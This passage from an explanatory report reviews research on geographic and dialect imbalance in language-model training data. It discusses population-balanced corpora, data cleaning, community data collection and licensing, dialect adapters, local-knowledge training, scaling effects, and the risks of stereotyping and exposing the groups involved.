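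In *Do we Name the Languages we Study?*, Ducel, Fort and colleagues (2022) manually checked 420 ACL papers from 1979 to 2020. They found that 55 percent named the language, 32 percent should have but didn't, and 13 percent had no particular language to name. Of the papers that should have named a language, about 63 percent did. At LREC, the conference on language resources, 80 or 90 percent of all papers named the language, depending on which of the study's counts one uses. Whenever researchers left out the language and Ducel and colleagues could work it out, it was English.

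Software then classified nearly 14,000 papers from the two conferences. ACL's yearly rate stayed mostly between 50 and 60 percent but rose in 2020. The data end in 2020, only a year after the blog post, so they can't show whether the rule has changed researchers' habits since.

Complying is also easy, because the software counted any paper that named the language it studied even once. Thirteen percent of ACL papers named a single language a single time. Naming English also doesn't show whether the data came from Lagos or Leeds, and most papers that introduce datasets don't name a country.

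### Sampling text by population

Developers can also correct a skew by taking less text from over-represented countries. Dunn and Adams (2020), in *Geographically-Balanced Gigaword Corpora for 50 Language Varieties*, did this with 423 billion words of web text, mostly sorted by country. They estimated how many people in each country use a language online:

online users of a language = population × share of people online × language's share of the country's web text

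A country's target share of the corpus is its number of online users divided by the total for all countries. The software removes 1,000 words at a time from whichever country exceeds its target by the most, until the corpus is the desired size. It never cuts a country below 1 million words.

The table applies the method to a corpus of 1,000 million English words from three countries. The figures are rounded or invented for illustration.

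| | United States | India | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 340 million | 1,450 million | 240 million |
| Share online | 95% | 60% | 45% |
| English share of web text | 95% | 40% | 90% |
| Online users of English | 307 million | 348 million | 97 million |
| Target share | 41% | 46% | 13% |
| Words available | 5,000 million | 1,000 million | 10 million |
| Words in the final corpus | 468 million | 522 million | 10 million |

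Nigeria gets 1 percent of the corpus instead of 13, because removing other countries' text doesn't add any Nigerian text. The developer could reach 13 percent by shrinking the corpus to about 77 million words, which is far too small to train a chatbot. Repeating every Nigerian page 13 times would also nominally reach that share, but it would give a few unusual pages a lot of influence, the same problem Rolf and colleagues found with large weights.

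Dunn and Adams acknowledge that their method reduces but does not eliminate the imbalance in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. They also estimate each language's share of the population from its share of web text. For example, this gives India 348 million English users, nearly three times the number of English speakers in its census.

The resulting English corpora don't follow population closely. One covers countries where English is mainly a first language, and the other covers countries such as India and Nigeria. They are separate because a single corpus would have included too little text from the traditional English-speaking countries. In the first corpus, Ireland supplies 25 percent of the words, slightly more than the United States, although it has about 1 percent of the population of the countries covered. Australia supplies 0.5 percent. In the second, Singapore supplies more than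 twice as many words as Nigeria. The method spread the text over more countries, but "population-balanced" is too strong a description.

Dunn and Adams compared their corpora with an ordinary web corpus. Word frequencies in the text from India, Nigeria and similar countries correlated at 0.61 with those in the ordinary corpus, compared with 0.71 for text from the first-language countries. They also trained simple models on each corpus to find the ten words closest in meaning to each of 1,000 common words. The lists from the balanced and ordinary corpora shared only about three of their ten words. So the choice of countries changes what a model learns, but the study didn't test whether balanced data helps a model answer anyone's questions better.

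He, Benhaim and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models* that how well a model predicts text in a language family depends on that family's share of the training data, and not on which other languages make up the rest. This lends some support to giving neglected language families more weight. It doesn't settle whether proportions matter in the same way for Nigerian and American English, which belong to the same family and share most of their patterns.

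Training a model on a deliberate mix of languages may not make it represent countries more evenly. Dunn, Adams and Tayyar Madabushi (2024), in *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others*, tested two model families, OPT and BLOOM. BLOOM's makers had chosen text in 46 languages, while OPT's text was mostly English, yet both families represented largely the same populations better than others.

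### Cleaning text without losing places

Cleaning a corpus can undo a careful choice of countries. In *Validating and Exploring Large Geographic Corpora*, Dunn (2024) measured the effect of each cleaning step on 427 billion words of web text. Removing near-identical passages cut Chinese from 6.7 to 1.2 percent of the corpus, while English barely changed. The same step removed 58 percent of Southern Africa's remaining words, compared with about 25 percent for both North America and the rest of sub-Saharan Africa.

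Dunn also tried a fairer way to find unusual pages, training a separate model for each combination of language and country so that Nigerian English was compared with other Nigerian English. The common method compares every page with Wikipedia, which can make ordinary Nigerian writing look like an error. Dunn judged the results by how closely the cleaned text resembled tweets from the same places. The match generally improved with each step, but more for some populations than others. The method needs at least 5 million words from a country, so it too is least useful for countries with little text.

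### Collecting data locally

Where a country has little text online, someone has to create more. Masakhane, a community of researchers who work on African languages, tries to do this with speakers as partners, not just suppliers of text. Nekoto and colleagues describe the approach in *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (2020). People without formal training in NLP could take part, for example by translating text or judging a system's output. The community produced translation benchmarks for more than 30 languages, with human evaluations for about a third of them.

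A later Masakhane project, *A Few Thousand Translations Go a Long Way!* (2022), tested how best to use such data. Adelani and colleagues collected news translations in 16 African languages. The most effective method they tried was to train a large existing model further on a small number of high-quality translations. This is direct evidence that local collection can improve a system, although it concerns translation between languages, not varieties of English.

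Newer projects are larger and concentrate on speech. The BBC reported in 2025 that African Next Voices had recorded 9,000 hours in 18 languages in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, with a $2.2 million grant from the Gates Foundation. The Indian Institute of Science leads Vaani, with funding from Google. Vaani records where each speaker lives, information that web text rarely includes. *Analyzing Language and Geographical Variation in Speech Representations Across 60 Indic Languages* (2026) used 1,158 hours of Vaani speech from 165 districts, with about three hours for each combination of language and district.

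Both projects mainly record local languages, so they will help a Yoruba speaker more than a customer in Lagos who writes in English. Both also depend on American money. Critics of such arrangements worry about extraction, where people give their voices for little or no pay and a foreign company sells the resulting product. Consent is also a problem, because someone who agreed to help researchers may not have expected to improve a commercial call centre.

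Some African researchers have responded with new licences. Under the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, from the University of Pretoria, users in Africa and other developing regions get easier terms, and users elsewhere are asked to share benefits with the community. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) introduces another licence with a similar aim and applies it to recordings in isiXhosa, a South African language.

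The main objection to these licences is that restrictions discourage use, and a dataset nobody uses won't improve any product. Their supporters can reply that fully open data has done little to pay the people who supplied it. To enforce a licence, a community would also have to discover that a company had trained on its recordings and then be able to afford a lawyer. The useful measure of success would be how much money or improved service reaches the speakers.

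### Training on rewritten text

Rewriting existing text is much cheaper than collecting new text. Ziems and colleagues used software to rewrite questions in Singapore English, and training a model on them removed most of its performance drop on that variety. The software can produce any amount of such text, and nobody has to write new answers to the questions.

Software that rewrites text by fixed rules can imitate a dialect poorly. Ziems and colleagues recruited 29 speakers of Chicano English to check the rules, but only 11 of Indian English and one of urban African American English. *EnDive* (2025), which reports that the software's success varies between dialects and datasets, instead gives GPT-4o three examples of a dialect and prompts it to rewrite the text. That may produce smoother text, but a language model can add stereotypes, and a fixed rule is easier to inspect.

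Many developers use adapters, small sets of extra parameters that they train without changing the original model. They can switch an adapter off for customers who write standard English, so performance for those customers needn't suffer. But the system then has to determine which customers need the adapter. *DADA* (2023) trains one adapter for each grammatical rule, such as leaving out the possessive "'s", and combines them as needed, so the system can respond to the features in a message without assigning its writer to a group.

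Adapters may also help with varieties for which a developer has no examples. *Task-Agnostic Low-Rank Adapters for Unseen English Dialects* (2023) trained a system on five different sets of four varieties and tested each version on Singapore English, which was in none of the sets. All five scored between 87.8 and 88.0 on judging whether sentences have similar meanings, so the choice of training varieties hardly mattered. However, the same rule-based software produced both the training and test text, so the result may not hold for what Singaporeans write. *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms* (2026) points out that most methods still need text or expertise for the target variety, and examines whether simply altering the letters of words can prepare a model for unfamiliar dialects.

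### What standard English loses

Painter and colleagues trained whole models rather than adapters. They first trained the models on 18 varieties of English, which lowered scores. They then trained them to follow instructions and to prefer answers rewritten in Australian, Indian or Northern British English. The table compares the original models with the final ones.

| Model | Standard English | African American English | Reasoning problems |
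|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 68.4 → 63.6 | 56.1 → 64.8 | 70.0 → 74.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.9 → 49.5 | 43.2 → 44.1 | 46.5 → 48.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.8 → 51.0 | 52.8 → 45.1 | 48.7 → 45.4 |

Qwen gained almost 9 points on African American English and lost about 5 on standard English, which might suit a company with many customers who use the dialect. Llama lost more than it gained, and Gemma got worse at everything. The study has no model that received the instruction training without the earlier text in the language varieties, so the gains may come from the instruction training rather than that text.

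The losses aren't inevitable. All three models are small, and a developer could mix standard English into the added text to help the model keep what it has learned. But a company that reports only the narrower gap could hide that most of its customers now get worse answers.

### Adding local facts

Training on dialect data doesn't supply missing local knowledge. *Marco-MoE* (2026) generated multiple-choice questions from regional documents and used them as about 10 percent of the text in the last phase of pretraining. Its models' scores on tests of local knowledge consistently improved. Many such tests also use multiple-choice questions, so some of the gain could come from practice with the format.

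*Learn Globally, Speak Locally* (2025) trained a model to reason about facts in five languages, with less consistent results. These are the model's scores for reasoning in English about five countries.

| Country in the question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 67.5% | 70.3% |
| India | 55.7% | 61.8% |
| Japan | 62.8% | 58.5% |
| Kenya | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| Thailand | 51.4% | 51.9% |

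The gap between the United States and India narrowed from 11.8 to 8.5 points, but the gap with Kenya widened from 10.9 to 13.1. Including a country's language in the training, as this project did with Swahili, therefore doesn't guarantee that the gap for that country will narrow.

Developers also have to find out whether a model lacks facts or the language. Romanou and colleagues looked for exam questions that a model answered correctly in English but not in the original language. These were almost as common among general questions as among regional ones, differing by at most 5.8 percentage points. When a model answers correctly only in English, it already has the fact, so more text in the original language would probably help more than another list of facts.

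### Naming the country and widening the panel

The easiest remedy is to tell the model which country the user is in. In tests by Wedgwood and colleagues, this helped GPT-5.4 much more than Claude Sonnet 4.6. This can only draw on information the model already has, and it can produce caricatures. A user's country is a better guide to practical matters, such as currency and public holidays, than to the user's opinions.

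Developers could also ask people in more countries to rate answers during post-training. The PRISM results are a good reason to try this, but the project's panels chose between finished models, and the researchers didn't train a new model on the ratings.

Nayeem and Rafiei recommend checking for regional skew at every stage, including in safety training data. They suggest using publishers' locations to choose a more balanced mix of text. They haven't tested whether this changes which spelling a model uses by default.

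### Whether larger models make this unnecessary

These remedies would be unnecessary if the gaps disappeared as models grew, which does happen in some areas. Held and colleagues found that their smallest models trained on one collection of text had an error measure 29 percent higher on humanities questions than on science and engineering questions. In their largest models, the difference was within 5 percent.

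Not all varieties of English followed this pattern, since the gap for Nigerian English widened. A developer also couldn't have found the worst-served variety by testing a small model. With the same collection of text, the small models handled Singapore's English slightly worse than Nigeria's, but in the largest model the gap with American English was about 2 percent for Singapore and 5 percent for Nigeria.

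Even Canadian English can be hard for models to identify. According to *DialectLLM*, Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, identified Canadian conversations correctly only 33 percent of the time and labelled 31 percent of them American. Some short conversations could belong to either country, but the model's mistakes still leaned towards American English, the variety with more data.

The evidence for rebalancing training data is incomplete. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) argues that training data may not be the main reason some groups gain less from scale. Held and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether adding text in a given language variety would reverse a widening gap. A developer can reasonably expect a larger model to serve Nigerians better than a smaller one does, but has no good evidence that it will serve them as well as it serves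 Americans, with or without extra data.

### Whether more data can stereotype or expose people

Adding data about a group can harm its members in ways that accuracy scores don't measure. Painter and colleagues trained models to write in particular varieties of English. One meant to write Northern British English described advice as aligning with "me core values". Another, meant to write Indian English, began "I am understanding that being late can be frustrating". Both use real grammatical features of those varieties, but a customer might think the company was mocking them.

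Part of the problem was how the researchers rewarded the models. In one method, a model earned a higher score for using more features from a linguistic database. When judges compared three training methods on Llama, they were least likely to pick this method's output as the most dialectal. People who know a variety recognise it by more than the number of its features. However, only two people judged each variety, and their agreement was modest.

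A developer can avoid most of this risk by training a system to understand a variety without imitating it. Painter and colleagues argue that users should at least be able to ask for replies in their own variety. A system could offer that option and still reply in the standard variety by default, which would spare people an imitation they didn't want.

Exposure is harder to avoid, because a system that recognises Nigerian English can also be used to guess that an anonymous writer is Nigerian, and an employer or a government could use the guess against them. Detailed documentation creates a similar danger on a smaller scale. Colleagues could probably identify the six annotators in the example data statement from their ages, sex and first languages. The statement could give broad age bands and leave out combinations that fit only one person, but developers would then know less about whose judgments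 the labels contain.
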